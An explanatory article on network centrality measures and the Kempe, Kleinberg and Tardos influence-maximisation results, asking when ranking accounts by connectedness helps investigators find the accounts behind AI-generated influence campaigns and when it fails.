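# Finding the influential accounts in AI-generated influence campaigns: when ranking accounts by network centrality works and when it fails

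## What are hubs, centrality and influence campaigns?

An influence campaign is an organised attempt to change what people believe or do, usually by people who hide who they are or what they want. On social media, the organisers typically use many accounts at once. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, found groups of accounts acting together on Twitter around US elections, the Hong Kong protests, the Syrian civil war and cryptocurrency trading. Investigators soon have more accounts than they can read, so they commonly rank the accounts by how well connected they are and start from the top. Whether that works depends on how the campaign's accounts connect to everyone else and on what the investigators hope to find.

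### Campaigns and their accounts

*Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) divides an influence campaign into three steps. Operators first create false accounts that look like ordinary users. Those accounts then produce and spread content, often in coordination. Finally, real users may share the content further, sometimes until it reaches the mainstream press. Campaigns vary widely in size. Of the state-backed operations that Twitter exposed and the paper covers, the Chinese one had 5,191 accounts, while two Venezuelan ones had 33 accounts combined but posted 9.5 million tweets.

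Meta, the owner of Facebook, defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour as "multiple assets, working in concert to engage in inauthentic behavior", where fake accounts are central to the operation. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the broader notion of coordinated behaviour, which covers suspiciously similar activity whether or not the accounts are authentic. The broader notion is more practical because outsiders can observe what accounts do but can rarely prove who runs them. In this sense, coordinated accounts are accounts that act together towards one aim, and some may belong to genuine activists. Similar activity doesn't prove coordination, however, since strangers also share the same memes and hashtags.

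A generated account is a false persona whose posts an AI model writes. The model often also chooses whom to follow, what to repost and when to reply. Operators used to rely on trolls, who are people playing a persona, and bots, which are accounts controlled by software. Di Marco and colleagues observe that language models make artificially managed accounts more realistic, easier to multiply and harder to tell from real users. An operator who can run a thousand believable accounts doesn't need to make any one of them famous, but it takes evidence to establish whether AI-run campaigns actually do without prominent accounts.

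### Degree

A network is a set of accounts and the connections between them. An account's degree is the number of connections it has, and a hub is an account whose degree is far above the network's average. For example, in a network of ten accounts, four accounts, A, B, C and D, all connect to one another. A fifth, H, connects to A and to five minor accounts that have no other connections. H has degree 6, A has 4, B, C and D have 3 each, and the minor accounts have 1 each. The average is 2.4, so H is the hub. If the same ten accounts were instead connected in a ring, each to its two neighbours, every account would have degree 2, so the degree distribution would be flat and there would be no hub.

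Large social platforms differ from the ring in that their degree distributions are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few accounts hold a very large share of all connections. According to *A Blue Start* (2025), the follower network of Bluesky, a platform similar to Twitter, joined 36.4 million users through 2.42 billion follows. About 13.6 million of those users had no followers. The rest had 106 on average, but a typical user had far fewer, because the most popular accounts raise the average.

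One way to measure this inequality is to divide the average of the squared degrees by the square of the average degree. The ratio is exactly 1 for the ring and about 1.46 (8.4 divided by 5.76) for the network around H. It can be much higher in a network with enormous hubs. *The Rise of Bluesky* (2025) reports that this ratio grew strongly during the surge of new users after the US elections, as a few accounts gathered large followings.

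A campaign's accounts can have similar follower counts even when follower counts across the platform are heavy-tailed. For example, a thousand fake accounts with forty followers each form a flat group, even on a platform where some users have millions.

### Centrality scores

A centrality score is any measure of an account's importance that an analyst computes from its position in a network. The simplest centrality score is degree. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003) write in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* that treating high-degree accounts as the influential ones "has long been a standard approach". H has the highest degree in the ten-account network, with 6.

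Distance centrality, also known as closeness, ranks accounts by their average number of steps to every other account, with the lowest average first. H is one step from six accounts and two steps from the other three, an average of 1.33, which again ranks it first. The rationale is that a message is more likely to arrive if it has fewer steps to travel.

Eigenvector centrality counts an account's connections but gives more weight to those that lead to high-scoring accounts. Because each score depends on other scores, the computation starts by giving every account the same score. It then repeatedly replaces each score with the sum of its neighbours' scores and rescales the results, until the scores stop changing. Here A comes first and H drops to fifth, because most of H's connections lead to accounts that no other account connects to.

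An account's k-shell score is the round in which it is removed from the network. Round 1 removes every account with only one connection, then any account that this leaves with one or none, and so on until no such account remains. Round 2 does the same for accounts with two or fewer connections, and round 3 for those with three or fewer. In the example, the five minor accounts are removed first. That leaves H with a single connection, to A, so H is also removed in round 1 and scores 1. A, B, C and D still have three connections each, so they remain until round 3 and score 3.

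| Account | Degree | Average distance | Eigenvector score (A = 1) | K-shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 6 | 1.33 | 0.62 | 1 |
| A | 4 | 1.56 | 1.00 | 3 |
| B, C, D (each) | 3 | 2.22 | 0.85 | 3 |
| Five minor accounts (each) | 1 | 2.22 | 0.20 | 1 |

The best-connected account in the network shares the lowest k-shell score with the minor ones. Kitsak, Gallos and colleagues (2010), in *Identifying influential spreaders in complex networks*, argued that a hub can deserve such a low score. They simulated the spread of an infection through four real networks, including friendships on a blogging site and contacts between Swedish hospital patients, and found many hubs at the edge of the network that spread little. K-shell predicted the size of an outbreak better than degree did when the outbreak began with one person. When it began with several, the highest-degree people together spread the infection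 further than those with the highest k-shell scores, who tend to sit close together and reach the same neighbours. The toy network is too small to show these effects. H would be a good place to start a message there, since the five minor accounts are half the network.

### Follower, repost and similarity networks

All these scores depend on what counts as a connection, and analysts of social media choose between three main answers.

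A follower network connects each account to the accounts that follow it. It shows who could see a post, though not who reads it.

A repost network connects two accounts when one reposts the other, so it records what people chose to pass on. On Twitter, it can make hubs look more central than they were. Suppose Ben reposts Ann, and Cem, who has never heard of Ann, sees the post through Ben and reposts it. Di Marco and colleagues explain that Twitter's data connect both Ben and Cem directly to Ann, which gives Ann an extra connection and hides Ben's part in the spread. *Recurrent patterns of user behavior in different electoral campaigns* (2026), an analysis of Twitter during the Spanish elections of 2015 and 2016, notes the same loss of intermediaries. Di Marco and colleagues partly correct for this by assuming that people repost from the most recent reposter they follow, which is sensible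 but may be wrong.

A similarity network connects two accounts when their behaviour is more alike than chance would explain, even if they have never interacted. Pacheco and colleagues build one by choosing a trace of behaviour, such as the images, links or hashtags that accounts share, listing which accounts left which traces, and computing how much each pair of accounts overlaps. If one account has reposted posts 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another has reposted 2, 3, 4 and 5, they have three of the five posts in common, an overlap of 0.6. Analysts usually give less weight to very popular items, because unrelated accounts often repost the same celebrity, and they often discard the weaker connections.

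The same account can be central in one of these networks and marginal in another. For example, a false account might have no followers and repost the same two hundred posts as fifty other false accounts. It is marginal in the follower network and, if nobody reposts it, in the repost network too. In the similarity network, however, it has fifty strong connections and may be among the most central accounts. Luceri and colleagues found that, in real campaigns, accounts Twitter had identified as part of a state operation tended to be in the middle of the similarity network, with ordinary users around the edge.

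Follower and repost networks also rank accounts differently. *Measuring User Influence in Twitter* (Cha, Haddadi and colleagues, 2010) compared the twenty most followed, most retweeted and most mentioned users in Twitter data from 2009. Only two people, Ashton Kutcher and Puff Daddy, made all three lists. Across 6 million users, the rankings by followers and by retweets were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.549 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but the paper attributes much of that to the many users who had hardly any followers or retweets. Among the top 1 per cent by followers, the correlation was 0.109. The gap also appears on other platforms. In *MisinfoTeleGraph* (2025), a dataset of German messages on Telegram, the channel AUF1 has more subscribers than Eva Herman's channel, about 253,000 against 185,000, but its degree is little more than a third of hers. *Who Leads in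 the Shadows?* (2025) finds that among Democrats in the US Congress, Representatives Dwight Evans and Donald Beyer are at the centre of the repost network on Bluesky, alongside far better-known colleagues such as Elizabeth Warren.

### Hub-based detection

Hub-based detection turns a centrality score into a procedure:

1. Collect posts on a subject, usually by keyword, hashtag or link, along with the accounts that wrote or reposted them.
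2. Build a network from those accounts.
3. Compute a centrality score for every account.
4. Sort the accounts by score and review the top k, where k is as many as the team has time to read.

The procedure takes little computation and needs no examples of known campaign accounts, but its results depend on filtering choices that can seem minor. Cha and colleagues cut 55 million accounts to 6 million by requiring a valid name and at least ten tweets. Di Marco and colleagues kept only the statistically significant connections in each repost network, and then only its largest connected piece. Both are reasonable ways to make the data manageable, but they may remove a new or poorly connected account before it is scored.

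The choice of centrality score also affects which accounts rank highest. *Analysing Health Misinformation with Advanced Centrality Metrics in Online Social Networks* (2025) lists the top accounts in one network by several scores. Of the top ten by eigenvector centrality, only three are also on the list for degree, while eight are on the list for betweenness, which counts how many of the shortest paths between other accounts run through a given account. A team reviewing ten accounts would therefore read a mostly different set if it ranked them by degree instead of eigenvector centrality. Investigators also have to choose a cut-off. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) describes a method by Luceri and colleagues that merges several similarity networks into one, ranks accounts by eigenvector centrality and tests a range of cut-offs. Such testing requires a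 set of accounts whose role is already known, which investigators seldom have at the start of a case.

Influence maximisation is the problem of choosing k accounts from which a message will spread furthest. Kempe and colleagues proved that a simple step-by-step method achieves at least about 63 per cent of the best possible spread. People who defend ranking accounts by centrality often cite research on this problem, but the result concerns where to start a message, and an investigator usually wants to know who started one.

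### Membership, reach and removal

To say that an account matters to a campaign can mean three different things.

Membership means that an account belongs to the campaign, even if no one has ever read its posts. Luceri and colleagues try to detect membership, and they check their results against the accounts that Twitter attributed to state operations.

An account has reach if its posts produce much of the campaign's exposure. Researchers can seldom observe exposure directly, so they tend to count reposts instead. *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior* (Verdolotti, Luceri and Giordano, 2026) uses one such measure, the total number of reposts received by an account's low-credibility posts. A politician who is not a member of the campaign but repeats its claim in good faith may have more reach than all of its members together.

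Removal means that taking the account out would lower the spread. Verdolotti and colleagues estimate this effect by deleting an account from the repost network and calculating the share of all reposts that disappears with it, counting both those it received and those it made. An account that reposts often but is never reposted therefore has some influence by this measure, though it has none by reach. The estimate assumes that everyone else behaves as before. Reach and removal can also differ when accounts duplicate each other's work. If twenty accounts push one claim to the same audience, each has considerable reach, but deleting any one of them changes almost nothing.

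Another way to measure the effect of removing an account is by how much the network breaks up. Without H, the ten-account network splits into a group of four and five isolated accounts, whereas without B the other nine stay connected. In *Fundamental difference between superblockers and superspreaders in networks*, Radicchi and Castellano (2016) compared the best members to remove for breaking up a network with the best members to start a message from. They used 51 real networks and a model in which each newly activated member gets one chance to activate each neighbour. The two sets were mostly different, and the best members to remove often did worse as starting points than the same number of members picked at random.

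## What did Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos prove, and does it depend on hubs?

Radicchi and Castellano's question about which members are best for starting a message comes from research on advertising. If a company can afford to give free samples or discounts to only a few people, whom should it choose in the hope that they will persuade their friends, who will then persuade others?

### The marketing problem

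Domingos and Richardson (2001), in *Mining the Network Value of Customers*, turned this into a computing problem by giving each customer two values. A customer's intrinsic value is the profit the company expects from selling to that customer. Their network value is the profit it expects from the people they influence, directly or through others. A discount that a customer's own purchases would never repay may still be worth offering if enough other people copy that customer. A loyal customer's discount may be wasted if friends would have persuaded them to buy anyway.

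Their data came from EachMovie, a site that recommended films to users based on ratings from others with similar taste. They calculated the network value of 9,585 active users for the film *Space Jam* and found that a few had very high values. They called this "the ideal situation" for targeted marketing, since a company could reach many people for the price of a few. *Mining Knowledge-Sharing Sites for Viral Marketing* (Richardson and Domingos, 2002) then studied Epinions, a product review site where some 75,000 users listed the reviewers they trusted. Trust had a heavy-tailed distribution, which Richardson and Domingos took as a sign that network values would be just as unequal and that viral marketing would be profitable. The most valuable customer in their model influenced 784 people. That customer was also 23 times as likely as the average person to buy the product, so connections only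 partly explained the customer's value.

Hubs thus first appeared in this research as an observation about two websites and a reason for optimism about marketing. The 2002 paper also contains a model in which ranking people individually is optimal. In this model, a person's chance of buying is a weighted average of their own inclination and their neighbours' chances of buying. Because the model is linear, the effect of advertising to one person doesn't depend on who else sees the advertisement. The company can calculate each person's effect separately and advertise to everyone whose effect justifies the cost. Richardson and Domingos did the calculation for the whole network in about a second. Each person's effect is the sum of the effects of the people they influence, weighted by the strength of that influence, so the score is closely related to eigenvector centrality rather than degree.

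Kempe and colleagues studied models in which the effects of seeds overlap. If two seeds would each win over the same person, that person counts only once, so a seed's value depends on which other seeds are chosen.

### Two models of spread

In both of their main models, every account is either inactive or active, and an active account stays active. Being active can mean having bought a product or, in an influence campaign, having taken up a claim and passed it on.

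The independent cascade model works as follows:

1. The seeds start out active and everyone else starts out inactive.
2. An account that has just become active gets one chance to activate each inactive neighbour. The attempt succeeds with a fixed probability for that pair of accounts, whatever has happened before.
3. The accounts that became active make their own attempts in the next step. Those that have already tried don't try again.
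4. The process ends when a step activates nobody.

In the linear threshold model, which builds on work by the sociologist Mark Granovetter and the economist Thomas Schelling, the influence of an account's neighbours adds up. Each account gives every neighbour a weight, and the weights total at most 1. Each account also draws a random threshold between 0 and 1 at the start, and becomes active once the total weight of its active neighbours reaches that threshold. Suppose an account gives its three neighbours weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and draws a threshold of 0.6. The first neighbour alone can't activate it, but the first two together can, since their weights total 0.8. The thresholds are random because the modeller doesn't know how easily each person is influenced.

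Both processes are random, so the same seeds can activate many accounts in one run and few in another. The spread σ(S) is the expected (average) number of active accounts at the end, including the seeds, when the process starts from the seed set S. In the cascade model, for example, suppose Ann activates Ben with probability 0.5, and Ben, once active, activates Cem with probability 0.5. Starting from Ann, the expected number of active accounts is 1 for Ann, plus 0.5 for Ben, plus 0.25 for Cem, so σ({Ann}) = 1.75. Influence maximisation is the problem of finding the set of k seeds with the largest σ.

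### Why nobody can simply compute the best seeds

There are too many possible sets of seeds to try them all. A network of 10,748 people, the size Kempe and colleagues used in their experiments, has more than 10^88 different sets of thirty seeds. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving every case of it would also give fast methods for many other problems, including some for which people have searched for one for decades without success.

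Their proof for the cascade model starts from one of those problems, Set Cover, the problem of deciding whether some k lists in a collection together contain every item. To turn it into a question about seeds, they represented each list and each item as an account, with each list's account certain to activate the accounts for its items. Anyone who could always find the best k seeds in such a network could also solve Set Cover. For the linear threshold model, they used a similar problem, Vertex Cover, the problem of deciding whether a network has k members such that every connection includes at least one of them.

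Every attempt in the Set Cover network succeeds, so chance plays no part. The problem is hard because the lists overlap. Each list is easy to judge alone, but its usefulness depends on what the other chosen lists already contain. A centrality ranking ignores this overlap because it scores accounts one at a time.

### Diminishing returns

The same overlap makes a good approximate answer possible, because a seed never adds more to a larger set than it would to a smaller set inside it. In the small example, adding Cem as a second seed alongside Ann raises Cem's chance of being active from a quarter to certainty, so the spread rises from 1.75 to 2.5, a gain of 0.75. Adding Cem to an empty set would have gained 1.

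Mathematicians call a function with this property submodular. In symbols, if every member of S is also in T, then for any account v:

σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S) ≥ σ(T ∪ {v}) − σ(T)

The left side is what v adds to the smaller set, and the right side is what it adds to the larger one. Kempe and colleagues proved that σ satisfies this inequality, which isn't obvious in a large network where thousands of random attempts interact. Their proof draws the random outcomes before the spread starts instead of during it.

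Each attempt at activation is like the toss of a biased coin. All the coins can be tossed before the process begins without changing the outcome, provided nobody looks at the results early. A connection is live if its coin came up a success and blocked if it didn't. An account ends up active exactly when a path of live connections leads to it from a seed. In the example there are two coins and four equally likely results. With both connections live, Ann reaches three accounts, including herself. With only the first live, she reaches two, and in the remaining two cases she reaches only herself. The average of 3, 2, 1 and 1 is 1.75, as before.

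Once the coins have landed, the accounts each seed can reach are fixed, and the active accounts are all those that at least one seed can reach. Making v a seed adds only the accounts that v can reach and the existing seeds can't. If the set of seeds grows, it still reaches everything it did before, so v adds the same number or fewer. Diminishing returns therefore hold for every possible result of the coin flips. The spread σ is a weighted average over those results, and averaging preserves diminishing returns, so σ has them too.

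For the linear threshold model, the proof replaces the coin flips with a different random choice. Each account picks at most one neighbour to listen to, choosing each neighbour with a probability equal to its weight. The account with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 listens to nobody one time in ten. If its first two neighbours are active, the chance that it picked one of them is 0.8, which is also the chance that a random threshold is at most 0.8. Kempe and colleagues showed that this match holds throughout the process, so the picks and thresholds activate the same sets of accounts with the same probabilities. The argument about reachable sets then applies unchanged.

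### The greedy method and its guarantee

The method itself is simple:

1. Start with no seeds.
2. For every account that isn't yet a seed, estimate how much the spread would grow if it became one.
3. Add the account with the largest gain.
4. Repeat until there are k seeds.

In 1978 George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that this procedure always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value for any function that has diminishing returns and never falls when the set grows. Kempe and colleagues later proved that spread in a network is such a function.

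The figure of 63 per cent follows from diminishing returns. Suppose the best k seeds have a spread of 100 and the greedy method has so far reached 40. Adding all k of the best seeds to the current ones would bring the spread to at least 100, a gain of at least 60. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of them alone to the current set must also total at least 60, so at least one of them must add 60/k or more. The greedy method always takes the largest gain, so each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37 per cent. The guarantee is 75 per cent for two seeds and about 65 per cent for ten, and it falls towards 63 per cent as k grows.

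Step 2 needs values of σ, which nobody knows how to calculate both exactly and quickly for a general network. Kempe and colleagues estimated them by simulating the process many times and averaging the results. Using estimates lowers the guarantee, but running more simulations can make the reduction as small as one likes. In the longer 2015 version of the paper, Kempe and colleagues also showed that no fast method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e in the independent cascade model, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. They knew of no such limit for the linear threshold model.

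The greedy method and a ranking by degree can choose different seeds. In one example network, accounts A and B have the same ten followers, C has six other followers, and every attempt at activation succeeds. An analyst who can choose two seeds and ranks by degree picks A and B, which activates A, B and their ten shared followers, 12 accounts in total. The greedy method also starts with a ten-follower account, say A, which activates 11 accounts. Adding B would then gain only B itself, while adding C would gain C and its six followers, so the greedy method picks A and C and activates 18.

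Degree does not appear in the proof. Kempe and colleagues state the result "for an arbitrary instance" of each model, which covers any pattern of connections, with or without enormous hubs, and, in the cascade model, any probabilities. The proof does require that extra exposure has diminishing returns on average, and it fails if, for example, everyone waits until a fixed share of their neighbours is active.

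In a ring of a thousand accounts, every account has two connections, so ranking by degree can't separate them. The choice of seeds still matters. Suppose each attempt to activate a neighbor succeeds half the time. A single seed then activates three accounts on average, itself and one on each side. Two adjacent seeds activate four, because each can spread in only one direction, while two seeds on opposite sides of the ring activate almost six. The greedy method finds a good pair even though the ring has no hubs. The high-degree shortcut works only when some accounts have more connections than others and those connections lead to different people.

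### How hubs did in the 2003 experiments

The 63 per cent guarantee covers the worst case, and a rule of thumb may do better than 63 per cent in practice. Kempe and colleagues therefore compared the greedy method with three alternatives: picking the accounts with the highest degree, picking those with the shortest average distance to all other accounts, and picking accounts at random.

Their network connected physicists who had written papers together, based on an online archive of high-energy physics theory. It had 10,748 researchers and connections between about 53,000 pairs. Pairs who had written several papers together had several parallel connections, to represent a stronger tie. The experiments used between 1 and 30 seeds, with 10,000 simulations for each set of seeds tested. Finding the first greedy seed this way takes more than 100 million simulations.

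They ran the comparison under four sets of rules. In the linear threshold version, a colleague's weight was their share of a researcher's co-authorship links, so a colleague who accounted for three of ten links had a weight of 0.3. Two versions of the independent cascade gave every link the same chance of activating a colleague, either 1 per cent or 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, a researcher who had written three papers with a colleague had three chances to activate them, or 27 per cent overall. The last version, the weighted cascade, made well-connected researchers harder to persuade through any one link. The chance per link was 1 per cent for a researcher with a hundred links and 25 per cent for a researcher with four.

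Under the linear threshold rules, greedy seeds outperformed the highest-degree seeds by about 18 per cent and the seeds chosen by distance by over 40 per cent. Random seeds did badly. The weighted cascade gave similar results, with total spread about a quarter lower. Degree was a fair guide in these two versions, though it missed a good deal of the possible spread. Kempe and colleagues attributed the loss to clustering, because many of the most central physicists work with each other and targeting all of them is unnecessary, as with A and B in the example above.

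At a cascade probability of 10 per cent, choosing more than 12 seeds at random activated more researchers than choosing the same number by either centrality ranking. One well-chosen seed activated almost a quarter of the network by itself. That cascade was very likely to include the other hubs, so making them seeds as well added almost nothing, and the total under both rankings levelled off at around 2,415 active researchers. Random seeds activated fewer researchers at first, but their total kept rising because some of them landed in parts of the network that the first cascade had missed. The greedy method chose its later seeds for what they would add to the first cascade, and its total kept growing slowly.

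At 1 per cent, each seed activated only three further people on average, far fewer than in the weighted cascade. Yet the weighted rules made the biggest hubs harder to activate, so the additional spread must have come from researchers with few links, who were much easier to activate under those rules. Kempe and colleagues concluded that the stronger effects "rely heavily on low-degree nodes as multipliers", but added that high-degree seeds remain a reasonable choice. Hubs may therefore be good places to start a message even when people with few links do most of the spreading.

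These experiments used real connections but invented rules of influence, since nobody had measured how often one physicist persuades another. Co-authorship also differs from following someone on social media because each paper links all its authors to one another, which may produce more overlap between hubs than a platform would. A second co-authorship network, in theoretical computer science, gave very similar results, but its links form in the same way.

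### Better shortcuts since 2003

Later work found that a modified degree ranking can work well for choosing seeds. Chen, Wang and Yang (2009), in *Efficient Influence Maximization in Social Networks*, proposed discounting an account's degree when some of its neighbours are already seeds. On two co-authorship networks, seeds chosen this way spread a message much further than seeds chosen by ordinary degree. A version tuned for a particular cascade model almost matched the greedy method and ran in milliseconds, while even a faster version of the greedy method took hours. Chen and colleagues presented this as a correction to the unfavourable impression of simple rules that the 2003 paper had left. However, the discount can miss shared followers. In the example with A, B and C, it would still choose A and B, because they aren't neighbours and their shared followers aren't seeds.

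Ten years later, Erkol, Castellano and Radicchi (2019) ran a much broader test in *Systematic comparison between methods for the detection of influential spreaders*. They compared 16 shortcuts with the greedy method on 100 real networks, 63 of them social, with between 100 and 30,000 members. They used the independent cascade model and chose up to 5 per cent of each network's members as seeds. They focused on the critical probability, around which messages go from dying out early to reaching much of the network. There, a version of degree that adjusts for the seeds already chosen achieved 96 per cent of the greedy method's spread, and most of the other shortcuts exceeded 90 per cent. Even random seeds achieved more than 60 per cent of the greedy method's spread at every probability tested.

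The gap between degree and greedy is therefore often smaller than the 18 per cent found in 2003, at least when seeds are plentiful. The 2003 figure came from thirty seeds, less than 0.3 per cent of the physicists' network. The result for random seeds also shows why the theorem's 63 per cent guarantee can be weak. The guarantee is relative to the best available set, so where almost any set does fairly well, it rules out very little.

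Erkol and colleagues also checked whether the methods chose the same seeds. At the critical probability, the adjusted degree ranking and the greedy method shared only about 55 per cent of their seeds, although their spread was nearly the same. Random choice would have produced an overlap of about 5 per cent. Repeated runs of the greedy method on the same network could also return different seeds, apparently because many different sets spread a message almost equally far.

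### Seeding and detection

Many different sets of seeds do equally well, so someone with a product to sell can use any of them. But an investigator who uses the same calculation to find the accounts behind a campaign needs to identify particular accounts.

| | Seeding | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the seeds | The person doing the calculation | The campaign's operator, beforehand |
| Information at the start | The whole network and the probabilities of spread | Part of the network and some of the activity on it |
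| Number of seeds | Set by the budget | Unknown |
| A good answer | Any set with a large spread | The accounts that the operator actually used |

If an operator secretly runs B and C in the earlier network of three popular accounts, the two activate 18 accounts together. A and C would also have activated 18, so an investigator who computes the best pair of seeds may get either pair. If the result is A and C, the investigator would accuse A, who is innocent, and overlook B. The calculation would still be correct, because its purpose is to find seeds with a large spread.

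The investigator's task is easier in this example because the operator is assumed to have chosen good seeds. The theorem compares the greedy method's seeds with the best possible ones, so it can't show which seeds someone else picked. To infer that an account probably was a seed because it would have been a good one, an investigator also needs an assumption about how the operator chose. If the operator recruited accounts by degree, for instance by paying the most followed people on a subject, a ranking by degree should find them. But if the operator opened five hundred new accounts and gave each a few dozen followers, the ranking would put those accounts near the bottom.

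Cost may push operators towards the second course. In the basic version of influence maximisation, every seed costs the same, whether it has ten connections or ten million. In reality, an operator can create an account for very little but has to buy or steal a famous one, or persuade its owner to help. Kempe and colleagues extended their result to the case where a marketer divides a budget among many actions, each of which raises some people's chances of becoming active. The guarantee in this version can come arbitrarily close to the original. If hubs are expensive to persuade, the best plan may spend nothing on them. Even when all seeds cost the same, random seeds beat hubs in one of the 2003 experiments, and a few extra seeds can make up for choosing them carelessly.

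The calculation also assumes that whoever runs it knows the whole network and the rules of spread. Erkol and colleagues made this usual assumption but called it "at least optimistic" and warned that errors could lead to serious mistakes about who the influential spreaders are. Kempe and colleagues noted in 2015 that anyone applying the models has to estimate the probabilities from past cascades. The usual methods of estimation assume that one person influences another equally strongly on every subject, and the models still needed thorough validation against real behaviour.

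There is some evidence that seeding can work when much of the network is unknown. Richardson and Domingos hid most of the Epinions network from their method and found that 5 per cent of the connections were enough to achieve 69 per cent of the extra profit available from viral marketing. They suggested that this works when connections are missing at random, because people whom many others trust then still stand out in the known part. The gaps in an investigator's data are rarely random, because the usual filters tend to drop new and poorly connected accounts, and an operator who wants to stay hidden has good reason to keep accounts that way.

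Some defensive work does resemble seeding. A platform or health agency that wants to spread a correction chooses where to start, so overlap and diminishing returns matter to it as they do to a marketer. Kempe and colleagues list several papers on this kind of problem, where the aim is to limit the spread of a harmful rumour or keep as many people as possible from taking it up. A defender can do this by choosing accounts that the operator has never touched.

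## How unequal must connections be before hubs carry most of the spread?

In the 2003 experiments, well-connected physicists were good seeds under some rules of spread and worse than randomly chosen ones under others. The result depends on how likely an active account is to activate a neighbour and on how unevenly connections are distributed among accounts.

### When a message keeps spreading

In the independent cascade model, a message's spread grows if each newly active account activates more than one other on average, and dies out if it activates fewer than one. That average depends on how many connections newly active accounts have, which is usually more than the mean for the network. An account with 100 connections has ten times as many routes by which a message can arrive as an account with 10, so well-connected accounts make up a larger share of the accounts a message reaches than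 of the whole network.

The symbol κ (kappa) stands for the average degree of an account that a message reaches along a randomly chosen connection. It equals the mean of the squared degrees divided by the mean degree:

κ = ⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩

Here k is an account's degree and the angle brackets mean an average over all accounts. In the ten-account network around H, the mean degree is 2.4 and the mean squared degree is 8.4, so κ is 3.5.

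A newly active account received the message through one of its connections, which leaves an average of κ − 1 others to pass it along. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the account activates p(κ − 1) others on average. This number is the growth factor. If it is 0.45, then 100 newly active accounts activate 45 more, those activate about 20, and the spread stops after reaching about 182 accounts in total, or 100 / (1 − 0.45).

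A message can spread in one network and die out in another with the same mean degree. Suppose two large networks both have a mean degree of 10, and p is 0.05. In a flat network, where every account has degree 10, κ is also 10 and the growth factor is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, so the message dies out. In a heavy-tailed network with a κ of 100, the growth factor is 0.05 × 99 = 4.95, so 100 newly active accounts activate about 495 others, who activate about 2,450 more. This growth continues until inactive accounts start to run out.

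### What the top 1 per cent hold and pass on

If every account has the same number of connections, any 1 per cent of accounts hold 1 per cent of the connections. If connections form between random pairs of accounts, the number of connections per account (its degree) follows a Poisson distribution and stays close to the mean. With a mean of 10, only about one account in 140 has 19 or more connections, and the top 1 per cent of accounts hold about 2 per cent of the connections. Under a power law with exponent 2.5, the number of accounts with degree k is proportional to k^−2.5, so accounts with twice the degree are nearly six times rarer. The top 1 per cent then hold a share of 0.01^(1/3), or about 22 per cent, of the connections.

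Hubs' share of the spread can be much larger than their share of the connections. Suppose that in every hundred accounts, 99 have 10 connections and one, the hub, has 100. The hubs hold about 9 per cent of the connections. But a message is ten times as likely to reach a given hub as a given ordinary account, and the hub can then pass it on to 99 accounts instead of 9, which is eleven times as many. One hub therefore does as much passing on as 110 ordinary accounts, and the hubs together do about 53 per cent of it. In a network of this shape, the top 1 per cent of accounts carry most of the spread once each has about ten times as many connections as an ordinary account.

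Under a power law, the answer also depends on how many connections the largest account has. The 22 per cent share assumes that degrees have no upper limit, in which case κ has none either. The table gives results for a mean degree of 10 when the largest account has about 225 or 2,900 connections.

| Network | κ | Growth factor at p = 0.05 | Connections held by top 1% | Passing on by top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
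| Flat | 10 | 0.45 | 1% | 1% |
| Poisson | 11 | 0.50 | 2% | 4% |
| Power law, largest degree 225 | 29 | 1.4 | 11% | about half |
| Power law, largest degree 2,900 | 100 | 4.95 | 19% | nearly nine-tenths |

The last column describes the early stage of a cascade. A hub passes a message on only once, so less connected accounts carry more of the spread later, after the hubs have passed it on.

Real networks differ as much as these invented ones. *Core-like groups result in invalidation of identifying super-spreader by k-shell decomposition* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2014) gives enough degree statistics to calculate κ for nine networks. One email network, with 1,133 members, has a mean degree of 9.6 and a κ of about 19. Another, with 12,625 members, has a mean degree of only 3.2 but a κ of about 110. At p = 0.05, the growth factor is about 0.9 in the first network and about 5.4 in the second,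 despite its lower mean degree.

### One hub and a thousand small accounts

These figures apply to hubs that receive a message and pass it on. A campaign's own accounts are seeds, which start out active, so their degree affects how many people they can activate but not whether they become active themselves.

Suppose a campaign runs one account of degree 1,000 and 1,000 accounts of degree 10. Every account in the surrounding network has degree 10, and p is 0.05, so the growth factor is 0.45.

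1. The hub activates 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 accounts directly.
2. Each of those leads to 1 / (1 − 0.45), or about 1.82, activations, counting itself, so the hub adds about 91 in total.
3. Each small account activates 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 accounts directly and adds about 0.91 in total.
4. The thousand small accounts together add about 909.

The hub produces a hundred times as much spread as any other account in the campaign, but only about 9 per cent of the total, because there are a thousand other accounts. An investigator who ranks the network by degree will find the hub at once, but can't use the ranking to tell the other accounts from the ordinary users around them, who have exactly as many connections.

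As long as the growth factor stays below 1, the hub's share of the spread equals its share of the campaign's connections, 1,000 out of 11,000, whatever the value of p. With 100 small accounts instead of 1,000, the hub would carry half of the spread.

The calculation assumes that campaign accounts don't connect to each other or share neighbours, and that the surrounding network is tree-like, meaning that paths outward from an account rarely return to an account they have already passed through. False accounts often break the first assumption by following each other. If each small account has five of its ten connections to other campaign accounts, its contribution halves and the hub's share rises to about 17 per cent. Shared audiences matter less when p is low. If the small accounts' 10,000 connections lead to only 2,000 people, each connected to five of the accounts, the accounts directly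 activate about 452 people instead of 500.

The formula assumes a tree-like network, so it overstates the spread where friends form clusters, because many onward connections lead to people who are already active. It can understate the spread where hubs mostly connect to other hubs, because a message that reaches one hub then easily reaches the others. The formula also gives every connection the same p. A celebrity's followers may be less likely than a friend to act on a post, which would lower the hub's share, or more likely if they trust the celebrity, which would raise it.

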